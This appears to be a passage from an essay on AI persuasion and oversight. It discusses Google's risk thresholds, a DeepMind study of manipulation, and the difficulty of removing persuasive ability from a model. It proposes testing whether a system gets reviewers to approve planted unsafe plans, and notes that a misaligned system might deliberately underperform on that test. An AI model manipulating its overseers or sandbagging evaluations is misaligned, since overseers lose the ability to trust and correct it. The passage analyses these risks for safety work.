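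Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit its models. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google has to show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model publicly, but not before using it internally or developing it further. This makes sense for propaganda, but a model's overseers mostly work inside the company. Google has a separate threshold for models that can get around basic oversight, which does cover risky internal uses. Its definition mentions a model's stealth and awareness of its circumstances but not persuasion, though a persuasive model might well meet it.

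Google DeepMind (2026) measured manipulation by randomly assigning people to explicit steering by a model, non-explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI, and recording their attitudes before and after. It separately measured how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well this works. Both matter for oversight, because a model that could manipulate people but never tries is safe only as long as its training keeps it from trying.

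### Whether persuasion can be limited by itself

Developers would give up much less by limiting persuasion if they could do it without making their systems worse at everything else. There is some reason to think they can, since of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, one was clearly more persuasive than the other. Developers can at least avoid training a system to change people's minds.

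Removing the ability altogether is much harder. Shah and colleagues write that deleting a dangerous ability from a trained model has so far been technically elusive, and might damage too many useful abilities to be practical. Persuasion seems an especially bad candidate for removal because the most effective instruction in the political experiments was to supply facts and evidence, which is also what an engineer wants from an assistant. A model that couldn't make a true claim convincing would be a poor teacher and no use as the opponent in a debate.

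Even a successful limit on eloquence would leave some of the danger in place, since it would not have helped the politician who trusted his AI because of its track record.

If developers can't limit persuasion by itself, they can either limit what the system can say and what it gains by saying it, or limit its general capability. Limiting general capability would give up far more, including help with medicine and AI safety. Developers would also have to choose the level of capability at which to stop, and existing thresholds are a poor guide because they mostly concern persuading the public rather than overseers.

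A better test of oversight would measure how often a system gets trained reviewers to approve unsafe plans that the company has planted. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 planted plans without a single wrong approval. That is feasible for short plans and very expensive for plans that take a week to review. A misaligned system might also deliberately be less persuasive during the test.

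A limit at one company also does little to restrain the others. Google writes that some of its precautions will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. If one company stops at a level its reviewers can handle and its competitors go further, the engineer's employer can still buy a more capable system elsewhere.
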